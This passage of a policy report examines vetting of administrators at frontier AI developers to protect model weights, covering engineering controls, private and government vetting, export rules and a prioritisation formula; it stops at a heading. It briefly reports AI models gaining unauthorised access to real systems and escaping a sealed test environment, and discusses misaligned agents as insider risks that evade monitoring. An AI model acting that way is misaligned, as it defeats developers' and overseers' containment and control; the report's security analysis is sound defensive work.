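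Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, shows that the company weighed a vetting project against engineering projects. In February 2026 its list of possible security research projects included a pilot of continuous vetting for high-risk roles. The list also included studies of confidential computing throughout model development and of a system in which staff could use models only through a controlled interface, without access to the weights. The two projects it chose in April, the secure research prototype and the check on outputs, were both engineering projects. Anthropic may still vet staff in other ways.

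Less is public about the other developers. Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-leader, estimated in *Security* in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, although some were well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company had published its level. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, where limiting a data centre's connection could not protect them.

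In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised two companies' public security commitments. He wrote that Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties went no further than SL2, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. Either company may have had stronger controls than it had promised.

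Outside checks have so far been narrow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but that review covers a different part of Anthropic's February report, not the appendix on weight security. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align its security programme broadly with established standards such as ISO 27001, which is a weaker claim than having passed an audit of these controls. It has since committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Evaluators could resolve much of the doubt about the controls by testing them with an administrator's credentials, as Nevo wants government testers to do. They would probably find some gaps, as NSA's auditors did.

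### The people who run the controls

Each control leaves somebody who could undermine it, and most of these people are themselves infrastructure or security staff.

| Control | Power it limits | Who could still undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time access | Browsing systems at will | People who set the rules and approve requests |
| Split keys | Opening the weights alone | Two key holders acting together |
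| Separate logs | Hiding actions | The logging team |
| Confidential computing | Reading memory beneath the application | The chip's maker and those who approve its software |
| Signed code only | Changing software on many machines | People who test and sign code |
| Limit on outbound data | Copying weights over the network | People who install and maintain the limiting device |

Administrators can also undermine a control by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its AI models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors separately exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, and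 that the route stayed open for several weeks, although nobody took model weights. Vetting would not have prevented the configuration error, but a second engineer checking the settings might have.

### Careless approvers and willing accomplices

Two-person control fails if the second person approves everything. Anthropic's February report contains some indirect evidence on this. Employees who used Claude Code usually had to approve unfamiliar commands before the tool ran them. The company judged this review weak, probably because almost every command was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking. An engineer who approves a trusted colleague's requests all day is likely to become careless in the same way.

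If a developer had 200 sensitive requests a day, spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take about 33 hours of work, or roughly four full-time reviewers. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take less than two hours in total, but the reviewers would probably miss a well-disguised request. The developer would do better to reduce the number of actions that need approval than to speed up the approvals.

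Deliberate collusion is probably rarer, but a foreign state could try to recruit two people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency whose catalogue of controls the SL5 draft extends, advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Having to recruit a second person also raises the risk that someone reports the approach. Suppose, for illustration, that each person approached has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. One approach would stay secret 70 per cent of the time, but two would both stay secret only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Unlike the software, vetting can raise the chance of a report, through training and a duty to report suspicious contacts.

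### Emergencies and the cost to research

The agency also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. An AI developer that allows emergency "break glass" access without a second approval could automatically alert several people whenever an engineer uses it. It could instead keep two approvers on call day and night, which costs more but preserves the second approval.

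Some equipment in the SL5 design would cut a connection if its encryption failed. This would protect secrets but also stop work, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide a safe backup.

Research would slow down even when nothing went wrong. Enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, so people would have to carry any data above the bandwidth limit on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Moving data by disk would also create sensitive jobs for the people who carry the disks and hold their keys. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme division of information usual in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable.

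Strong isolation also competes with simpler security work. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its secure research prototype by more than four months to focus on general security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The postponement may have been sensible, since unprotected laptops or forgotten accounts would make an isolated data centre much less valuable. But it also meant that administrators would keep their existing powers for longer.

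### A smaller group to vet

Engineering controls cannot replace vetting, but they can greatly reduce the number of people who need the deepest checks. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 500 administrators, any of whom could copy weights or change the software on many machines. After it installs the controls, 20 people can sign code for the enclaves, ten hold parts of keys, six run the separate logs, and nine manage accounts and the bandwidth limits. The developer now needs to vet 45 people in depth instead of 500, provided nobody holds two roles meant to check each other. It still needs basic identity checks for the other 455.

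Vetting those 45 would be easier, but a mistake about one of them, especially someone who signs code, could do more harm. The developer could require two people to sign each program, and would want to review their work as well as their backgrounds.

People who favour the strongest technical controls have not proposed abandoning vetting. Nevo recommends limits on data transfer and controlled interfaces alongside better screening, and would admit only vetted people to the most secure data centres. Thiergart and colleagues rely on vetted custodians. Both keep vetting because some people must be able to enter the building, hold the keys and repair the machines.

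The number of people who need vetting also depends on when the controls arrive. Until then, many administrators besides the future custodians can still reach the weights, so a developer would have to vet a larger group at first. It should reduce the depth of vetting for each role only after tests show that the role has lost its dangerous permissions.

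## What vetting can an AI developer obtain today, and how scarce is it?

An AI developer can vet its administrators privately, using a screening firm and its own security staff. It can obtain government clearances only for those who work on classified contracts. Government investigators can check records that no private employer may see, but a clearance is meant to protect the government's secrets, not a company's model weights. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting, but he did not specify what form that help should take.

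### A private version of a clearance

The most detailed public plan for private vetting is the SL5 Task Force's scheme of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues call it the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme. A developer would assign every position a level based on its access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure, and would review that level every year and whenever the job changed significantly. An identity manager who never opens a file of weights could still hold a high level because of their access to infrastructure.

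At every level, employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on Standard Form 86, the US government's questionnaire for clearance applicants. The government form asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and police records. A developer could ask much the same questions, but could check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, interviewers would also speak to the employee and to people who know them.

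The employee's obligations increase with the level:

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire, closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Questionnaire, interviews, closer monitoring | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person control |
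| SenL-5 | Questionnaire, interviews, intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The developer would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if somebody moved to a higher level or monitoring raised a concern. Both intervals are much shorter than those at nuclear plants and electricity companies. They are also close together, so most of the work would go on people with little access. Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff, with 45 at SenL-5 and, for simplicity, everyone else at SenL-1. Each year it would rescreen about 42 people at SenL-5 (45 × 12/13) and 2,637 at SenL-1 (3,955 × 12/18). A company short of investigators could reasonably lengthen the interval for SenL-1.

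Applicants also have less reason to be truthful on a private questionnaire, because lying to a company mainly risks the job, whereas knowingly lying on the government's form is a federal crime. An employer can't search the suspicious transaction reports that banks file confidentially with the government, or ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's referee works for a foreign state. Federal law also bars most private employers from requiring a polygraph, though this matters less because polygraphs have a poor record in screening.

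*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes adapting government clearances for people at private AI labs who handle weights, training data, code or new methods, but notes that some elements would not transfer to unclassified work. Government investigations cover mental health treatment and social media, which commercial checks typically leave out.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attackers they consider. They describe operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built over decades. A state with those resources could fabricate a convincing past for its recruit, including referees who can be reached by phone. The draft therefore leaves open whether companies will need government involvement, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

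It also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, or who work in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. A firm that can search American court records in a day may get nothing useful from a country that keeps such records secret. The absence of a record would then be weak evidence about the applicant, and the firm would have to rely mostly on the interviews.

Unlike a government adjudicator, a developer that vets its own administrators also depends on their work to finish its training runs. Its security chief might therefore come under pressure to pass an engineer whom nobody else could replace. The developer could reduce this pressure by having an outside panel decide the hardest cases.

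### California's law on background reports

Most frontier AI developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates reports on a person's character and way of life. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, from the online law and policy journal Just Security, sets out the main requirements. An employer that orders such a report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy.

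The right to a copy makes counter-intelligence checks difficult. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-partisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, a candidate should not see a counter-intelligence assessment.

For example, a screening firm might find that an applicant's former business partner works for a front company of a foreign intelligence service. If the applicant is a recruit of that service, a copy of the report would show the service which connection to hide when it prepares its next recruit. But if the applicant didn't know about the partner's link to the service, the copy might be their only chance to explain. Most people whom any screening process flags are likely to be loyal, so the right to a copy protects far more innocent applicants than spies.

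The law does not ban foreign-influence checks. A developer could ask the outside firm only for facts it was willing to disclose, such as company directorships and court cases, and have its own staff assess them. A developer that does all the research in-house avoids some of the duties but not all, because California generally requires employers to hand over the public records they collect about an applicant. The law relaxes its notice rules when an employer already suspects someone of misconduct, but that exception doesn't cover routine screening.

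Monitoring people after hiring raises similar questions. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether their scheme's monitoring is feasible under the California act, the state's consumer privacy law, or Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. A developer with offices in several states might have to monitor two administrators differently even if they have identical permissions.

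Just Security suggests that government agencies could ease the conflict by keeping the sensitive information themselves and giving the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

A bare recommendation would protect the government's sources but leave the company unable to judge the strength of the evidence. The employee could lose a job without learning why. People who are refused a government clearance can normally see at least a summary of the reasons and appeal. A recommendation scheme would need similar protections, with appeals heard by an official who can read the secret evidence.

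### Clearances for classified work

Before its staff can get clearances through it, a private company needs a facility clearance, which is a government decision that the company is eligible to handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a contract that requires classified information, so it cannot apply on its own initiative. Officials also check whether foreign owners could influence the company.

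The company may then request clearances for employees who need classified information for their work. Federal rules require contractors to keep these requests to a minimum and forbid them from building up a pool of cleared staff for later use. So even a developer with a classified contract could not obtain clearances for 500 administrators merely because they run the machines that hold its model weights.

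OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* shows what the government route involves. The specialist will track clearances, enter records in government systems, arrange briefings and visits, and guide employees through security forms. The job pays between $126,000 and $175,000, and candidates must already have Top Secret eligibility and access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. OpenAI refers to a "high-volume operational queue", which suggests that more than a handful of its employees need government approvals, though the advertisement gives no number.

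This work is meant to let employees support classified government programmes. A cleared engineer might also be on call for OpenAI's training cluster, and the company would then benefit from an investigation that it could not have requested for that role. The Defense Department's rules for cloud providers could have a similar effect on the administrators of systems that a developer sells to the department. In both cases, the government customer's needs determine who is investigated, so an administrator who serves no such customer could have far more power over the weights without being investigated.

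This route also depends on the company's relations with the government. In NSPM-11, the White House directed agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued.

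A developer that lost its classified contracts in such a dispute would also lose the basis for its employees' clearances, and the continuous vetting that comes with those clearances would normally end. A company that plans its security around clearances would therefore need a private vetting scheme to fall back on.

### Employees who are not citizens

Executive Order 12968 (1995) normally restricts clearances to US citizens. An agency with compelling reasons can give limited access to a non-citizen who has special expertise. This access covers only a specific programme and only information that the United States could release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Contractors' employees cannot receive Top Secret information through this kind of access.

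This restriction matters more at an AI developer than at a typical defence contractor. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The estimate covers researchers, not administrators, and includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The companies do not publish figures for their own staff.

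The case of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder, who has pleaded not guilty, shows a gap in the rules. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that he is a Saudi citizen and has been a permanent US resident since September 2020. He could not ordinarily have held a security clearance because he is not a US citizen, and the main US export rules would not count him as a foreign person because he is a permanent resident. Neither the clearance system nor the export rules would have required anyone to investigate him before he joined the company in July 2025.

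Export rules give developers a reason to screen other foreign employees. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-assessment.

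Just Security argues that AI developers should adapt these plans and match the depth of screening to each person's access. For most staff, developers would check only immigration status and government watchlists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their ties to particular countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire, undergo continuous vetting and be assessed against criteria borrowed from the government's clearance guidelines. Many administrators would belong to this last group.

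The questions about foreign ties come from the rules on military exports, which in some circumstances allow access regardless of nationality if screening finds no sign that the person might divert the technology. Such signs include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there. An American with an undisclosed business partner in Shanghai might therefore fail a screening that an administrator born in China could pass after 20 years in California with no such ties. US law also limits discrimination by national origin and citizenship, so a developer has legal as well as practical reasons to look at conduct instead.

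Some people would still need an export licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach somebody else. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Citizens of some partner countries are covered by exceptions, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technology. Keeping an administrator away from controlled work could be difficult, because root access may let them open files that the job never requires.

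### The June 2026 cut-off

An AI developer can quickly lose the use of its foreign employees. RUSI quotes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by "any foreign national", expressly including Anthropic's own employees. Just Security describes the action as requiring a licence before any foreign person is given access.

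Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and blocked its foreign employees' access to them. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. The settlement covered only those two models.

The published accounts do not describe how the order affected the people who ran Anthropic's machines. In a hypothetical case where four of the ten engineers who shared night duty on a cluster were foreign nationals, the other six would have to cover every shift. During a serious fault, the company would have to choose between leaving the system broken and violating the order.

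If the government had already agreed on a way to vet foreign employees individually, it could have exempted those who passed, which might have limited the damage. But the official justification concerned technologies essential to national security, and RUSI also reported a disagreement about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Vetting would not have removed the reason for the order, because neither concern arose from the conduct of any Anthropic employee.

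Officials might also have ignored the results of individual vetting. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, members of the administration had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Individual vetting can replace a ban by nationality only if the government prefers vetting. The episode is good evidence that the lack of an agreed way to assess foreign staff does harm, but it doesn't show that a vetting scheme would have kept Anthropic's models running.

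### The help promised in NSPM-11

A week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed NSPM-11. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI technologies. The NSA was to act through its AI Security Center.

The partnerships "may" include help with vetting, sharing intelligence on threats, testing defences with simulated attacks, joint security research and better protection for data centres. Agencies could therefore meet the deadline without vetting any employees. The White House also made the work subject to available funds and gave nobody a right to enforce the memorandum in court. The memorandum does not mention administrators or settle who would pay, which records agencies would search or how many people they would vet.

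"Assisting with personnel vetting" could mean very different things in practice. The options below are illustrations, not a list from the memorandum.

| Form of help | What the developer gains | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on questions, interviews and warning signs | Better private vetting | Few officials with the time to give it |
| Checking names against government records | Information that no private firm can obtain | Consent, secrecy and a fair appeal |
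| A full investigation and a government decision | Vetting close to that for a clearance | Investigators' time and a legal basis for unclassified work |
| A clearance | Continuous vetting and eligibility for secret briefings | Sponsorship, a classified need and citizenship |

Checking names looks like the best value of the four. It deals with the main weakness of private vetting, the lack of access to intelligence records, without requiring an investigator to interview neighbours. It could also cover non-citizens, because the result would not have to be a clearance. But it would only find people the government already had some reason to know about, so a newly recruited administrator with no record would pass.

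Full investigations would offer more, since an investigator could speak to former supervisors and follow up on their answers. But they would use the same investigators and adjudicators as every other clearance, so their value to AI developers depends on how long the wait is.

The memorandum may create another, narrower route. In it, the White House told OPM to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on for national security problems. Members who worked on secret matters would presumably need clearances. But like OpenAI's classified programmes, the reserve would select people for their usefulness to the government, which might favour researchers over the people who maintain a company's log-in system.

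### How long is the queue?

Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (2026) cites GAO's February 2026 report on how long initial Top Secret clearances take. As of early 2025, the fastest 90 per cent took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. The average for all applicants, including the slowest tenth, was longer. The later figure for industry, 243 days, covers a different group, so we cannot tell from the two figures whether the wait grew.

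How much these delays affect a developer depends on how many administrators it hires. If a company added or replaced 100 administrators a year (an invented figure) and each waited 206 days for a decision, about 56 would be waiting at any moment (100 × 206/365). If the government met its goal of 114 days, the number would fall to 31. Reassignments cause similar delays. If an engineer whom OpenAI moved to security work in August 2026 needed a clearance, and it took 243 days, the engineer would not have it until about April 2027.

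Employers often handle such waits by letting people start early, which risks temporary access becoming permanent. In January 2025, Trump authorised interim access to highly classified information for up to six months, so that new officials could start work during their investigations. Homeland Security News Wire cites an MS Now report that one of his aides worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, and had declined several times to begin it. The aide later received a clearance.

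An AI developer could avoid this by making temporary access expire automatically. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during private vetting only if extra controls compensated for the missing information. An administrator might, for example, work under a colleague's supervision and have no role in approving other people's access.

A few hundred administrators would make little difference to the national total. If five developers each put forward 500 people, another invented figure, the 2,500 applicants would equal about 0.06 per cent of the four million US clearance holders mentioned by Steve Kelly, the former FBI agent. A better comparison is the number of new cases the government can handle each year. At an invented rate of 100,000 initial Top Secret cases a year, 2,500 more would take about nine days. If the five companies each put forward 4,000 employees, the 20,000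 cases would take 73 days.

Larger shocks to the system have led to long backlogs. In 2014 OPM ended its contracts with US Investigations Services, the firm that had carried out Snowden's reinvestigation and was then the government's largest supplier of investigators. The backlog of background investigations grew to about 725,000 cases by April 2018, and officials did not reduce it to roughly 200,000 until early 2020. Adding 2,500 administrators to the April 2018 backlog would have increased it by only about one case in 290, but the administrators themselves would have waited a very long time.

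A developer might not be able to get its staff vetted sooner by paying more. The government normally pays for the investigations that contractors' employees need for classified work, so companies have little financial reason to limit their requests. Officials therefore have to ration investigations through rules about who needs one.

### Investigators, sponsors, law or citizenship?

Most administrators at an AI developer cannot be put forward for a security clearance, because protecting a private company's property is not a reason for granting one. The shortage of investigators is therefore not yet the main obstacle for them. As an invented example of the separate limits, a developer might have 500 administrators, 300 of them US citizens, and classified contracts that create 60 administrator jobs requiring a clearance.

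| Change to the present rules | Administrators the developer could put forward |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Twice as many investigators | 60, with a shorter wait |
| Non-citizens become eligible | 60, from a wider choice of people |
| Guarding model weights becomes a valid reason | 300 |
| Guarding weights becomes a valid reason and non-citizens become eligible | 500 |

Recognising a new reason for vetting makes the largest difference in this example. The citizenship rule has the next largest effect, but it excludes 200 people only once that reason is recognised. Extra investigators would become useful if the new rules added thousands of people to the queue.

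The government could not easily avoid the problem by classifying the weights. Under the order that governs classification, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it, and a private developer's weights normally meet none of these conditions. If officials did classify them, every employee without a clearance, including nearly all non-citizens, would lose access to the weights. Existing staff would need clearances all at once, and the disruption could last much longer than Anthropic's 18 days.

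A government clearance can cover access to dangerous material as well as secrets. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order, a clearance can make somebody eligible for access to special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Model weights resemble this material in that a thief could use them without reading any secret document. A law or order that treated access to the most capable weights the same way would provide a reason to vet administrators even if their employer had no government contract.

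Even then, sponsorship would remain a practical problem, because some agency would have to take responsibility for AI developers' staff, pay for the investigations and decide the difficult cases. The Energy Department would be a natural candidate, since it already handles such cases and is one of the agencies that NSPM-11 directs to form partnerships. The NSA knows more about protecting networks, but employees might reasonably object to an intelligence agency holding files on their debts, families and medical history.

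The limits also differ in who could change them. The President could revise the executive orders that restrict clearances to citizens and to classified work, though the security agencies might resist. Congress would have to fund a large scheme and legislate to override California's reporting law. AI developers control none of this, but they can prepare by listing their administrators, collecting the questionnaires and obtaining consent to share them. A prepared developer could give an agency a short list of people and their permissions as soon as a vetting route opened.

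## Should administrators be vetted first?

Before an AI developer could have its administrators vetted, it would have to identify them. Job titles are a poor guide, because they would include people who only repair laptops and leave out a researcher with root access to the training cluster. A list based on permissions would be more accurate, but it would also include employees of other companies and some software, which can't be vetted. Whether the people on the list should be vetted before researchers depends on how much risk vetting would remove in each group and how else the company could reduce that risk.

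### Building the list from permissions

The developer could start with the few actions it most fears, such as copying the weights, changing the software on every machine or switching off the logs, and list the accounts that can perform each one. It would then identify who can take over those accounts, for instance by resetting a password, and who can change the programs those accounts run. It would add these people's accounts to the list and repeat the check until it found nobody new.

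In an invented example, 20 people can copy the weights. The first round adds eight identity administrators who can reset those people's passwords and 12 engineers who can change the storage software. The second adds 15 release engineers, who maintain the system that installs updates to the storage software. The third adds three employees of an outside support firm who can reset the release engineers' passwords, and the fourth adds nobody. The 20 people the company would have thought of first make up about a third of the final list of 58.

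The maintainers of the release system are easy to overlook. The system packages code that reviewers have approved and installs it on thousands of machines. Someone who controls this process but has no permission to open the model weights can still add code after the review, as the attackers did at SolarWinds.

Some of the 58 will have permissions left over from an old job. The company can withdraw those, which is quicker than vetting.

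### Cloud and data-centre staff

AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose staff can reach the machines but don't work for the developer. The length of the list depends heavily on definitions, as an online argument about Anthropic's security commitments shows. Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined by their access to systems that process model weights, from the attackers it promised to withstand. Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could more or less walk up to those systems. An Anthropic employee replied that he counted such people as insiders, so the threat fell outside the company's commitments.

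Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee had understood the definition to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. He also guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to copy the weights out. These numbers are informal guesses, but they differ by a factor of at least 20, and a company that had planned for 100 investigations could not easily carry out 2,000.

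Checking what each person's permissions allow them to do would settle part of the argument. A technician who replaces failed disks could take one, but couldn't read the data if the company had encrypted the disk and kept the key elsewhere. An engineer who maintains the cloud company's virtualisation software might be able to read the memory of a running machine. The engineer belongs on the list and the technician may not, although both work for the same outside firm.

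The developer cannot order another company's employees to fill in a questionnaire, so it would have to write the requirement into its contracts. Thiergart and colleagues would assign Sensitivity Levels to the staff of outside developers as well as the AI developer's own, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. A custodian would have to escort a vendor's employee at all times in the protected areas, and the AI developer would log everything the visitor did. The custodian would have to understand the work, which Microsoft's "digital escorts" often did not.

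### Contractors and the Mythos breach

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because it was good at finding software flaws. According to Bloomberg's source, the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

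*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, aided by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

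In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson said Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The spokesperson said the company had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, but did not confirm Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. The reports concern people using the model, and none describes a theft of weights.

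Nothing in these accounts suggests that the contractor's employee was an administrator, so a list of Anthropic's own administrators would not have included this person. Deeper vetting might not have helped either, since someone who wants to try a new model may have a clean record and no foreign ties. If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic needed to prevent a vendor's log-in from giving access to a model whose location somebody had guessed.

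David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that companies need to limit who has access to their most vital systems. About 40 companies had permission to use the model, and he thought thousands of their employees probably had access. The incident is a good reason for a company to include contractors when it lists who has which permissions, but a weaker reason to investigate every contractor in depth.

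### AI agents with administrators' permissions

Some of the accounts on the list will belong to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and commands. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its internal use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access "weren't built for". It had reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing (non-expiring) access to systems that contain model weights or customer data.

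Background checks don't work on an AI agent, because it has no former employers, debts or relatives. Most US insider-risk rules also have a gap for agents, since they refer to "a person" or to personnel, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They want the government to test models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will be used, monitor them continuously, and add controls that limit the damage if a model evades the tests and monitoring. Their memo is about government agencies and contractors, but an AI developer could take the same steps.

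Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff as an insider risk. Much of their evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that a model may not behave the same way in ordinary use. But some incidents have happened outside such experiments. In its post, Anthropic mentions its own models' unauthorised access to real systems and OpenAI's disclosure that models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment.

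A developer can give the same model a fake chance to steal something, repeat the test a thousand times, and count how often it tries, which no employer could do with a person. But agents that run on the same model share its faults. If one would misuse its permissions in a certain situation, a thousand others might do so at the same moment, whereas a disloyal administrator usually acts alone.

When an agent has root access, vetting still applies to the people who set its permissions, write its standing instructions or maintain the software that monitors it, even if none of them has root access personally.

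### A rule for deciding whom to vet

When vetting is scarce, each case should go where it prevents the most expected harm for its cost. A simple formula for the value of vetting one person is:

value = (p × h × r) ÷ c

Here p is the chance that the person will betray the company, h is the harm their access would allow, r is the share of that risk that vetting removes, and c is the cost of the case.

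In this example, which uses invented figures, administrators and researchers are equally likely to betray the company and cost the same to vet, so p and c cancel out. A researcher could do 1 unit of harm and an administrator 5. If vetting removes 10 per cent of an administrator's risk and 30 per cent of a researcher's, the administrator scores 0.5 (5 × 0.1) and the researcher 0.3 (1 × 0.3), so administrators come first. If engineering controls then cut the harm an administrator could do from 5 to 2, the administrator's score falls to 0.2 and researchers come first. The scores are equal when an administrator could do three times as much harm as a researcher, and administrators come first only above that ratio.

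Other plausible changes also reverse the order:

| Assumption | Administrator's score | Researcher's score | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.3 | Administrators |
| Controls cut the administrator's harm to 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Researchers |
| The same controls, but researchers cost twice as much to vet | 0.2 | 0.15 | Administrators |
| Starting figures, but researchers are twice as likely to betray | 0.5 | 0.6 | Researchers |

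Researchers might well cost more to vet than administrators if many of them grew up abroad and their records are hard to obtain. The recorded cases do not show whether researchers or administrators are more likely to steal.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that vetting works three times better on researchers than on administrators. One reason to expect a difference is that some administrators can alter the company records that continuing checks rely on, but nobody has measured the difference. If vetting removed the same share of risk in both groups, administrators would come first whenever they could do more harm than researchers.

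A company that is unsure whether its controls work can average the possible harm figures. If it thinks an administrator's harm is equally likely to be 5 or 2, the average is 3.5 and the score is 0.35, slightly above the researcher's 0.3. It should therefore keep vetting administrators first until tests confirm that the controls have reduced the harm an administrator can do.

The rule is better for ranking individuals than professions. Someone who signs code for every machine might have a harm figure of 20 and a score of 2, while most administrators score far lower. A researcher who knows the company's whole training method might have a harm figure of 10 but a score of 3, and so rank above everyone else mentioned here.

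A company and a government would also score the same person differently. Nevo observes that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises their AI systems. For example, a back door that a foreign state plants for use in a war does the company no harm in peacetime. A government paying for the vetting should count all of the harm. This would tend to move administrators up its list, because they are well placed to install such a back door.

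### The case for administrators first

The federal rules on position designation and the nuclear industry's access rule both support vetting most closely the people who could do great damage unnoticed. Just Security applies the same idea to AI developers, and its strictest screening tier would include many administrators.

Supporters can point out that the group is small enough to vet completely. The formula omits group size, but size matters in practice because a foreign service needs only one recruit and can concentrate on whoever remains unvetted. A company can vet 50 or 500 administrators in a reasonable time, while one that began with several thousand staff would leave most of them unchecked for years. The argument's weakness is that the number of administrators can be hard to establish. NSA could not say how many privileged users it had, and Habryka's estimate for Anthropic was at least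 20 times as high under one reading of "sophisticated insiders" as under the other.

Administrators also have wider access than most researchers. One compromised account might expose every model the company has trained, and administrators were almost certainly over-represented among detected saboteurs. These are good reasons not to treat all technical staff alike. They are weaker reasons to vet administrators before a senior researcher who also has wide permissions, but a list based on permissions would include that researcher anyway.

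The most persuasive argument for vetting administrators first is that other safeguards depend on them. A company that vets its researchers will also want to monitor them, which requires logs it can trust. If a foreign service recruits both a researcher and the person who runs the logs, vetting the other researchers will not help expose the theft. The formula leaves out this risk unless the company counts the loss of every safeguard an administrator could disable as part of the harm. Separate logs and split keys reduce the number of people with this power, but some administrators will always have it.

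### The case against

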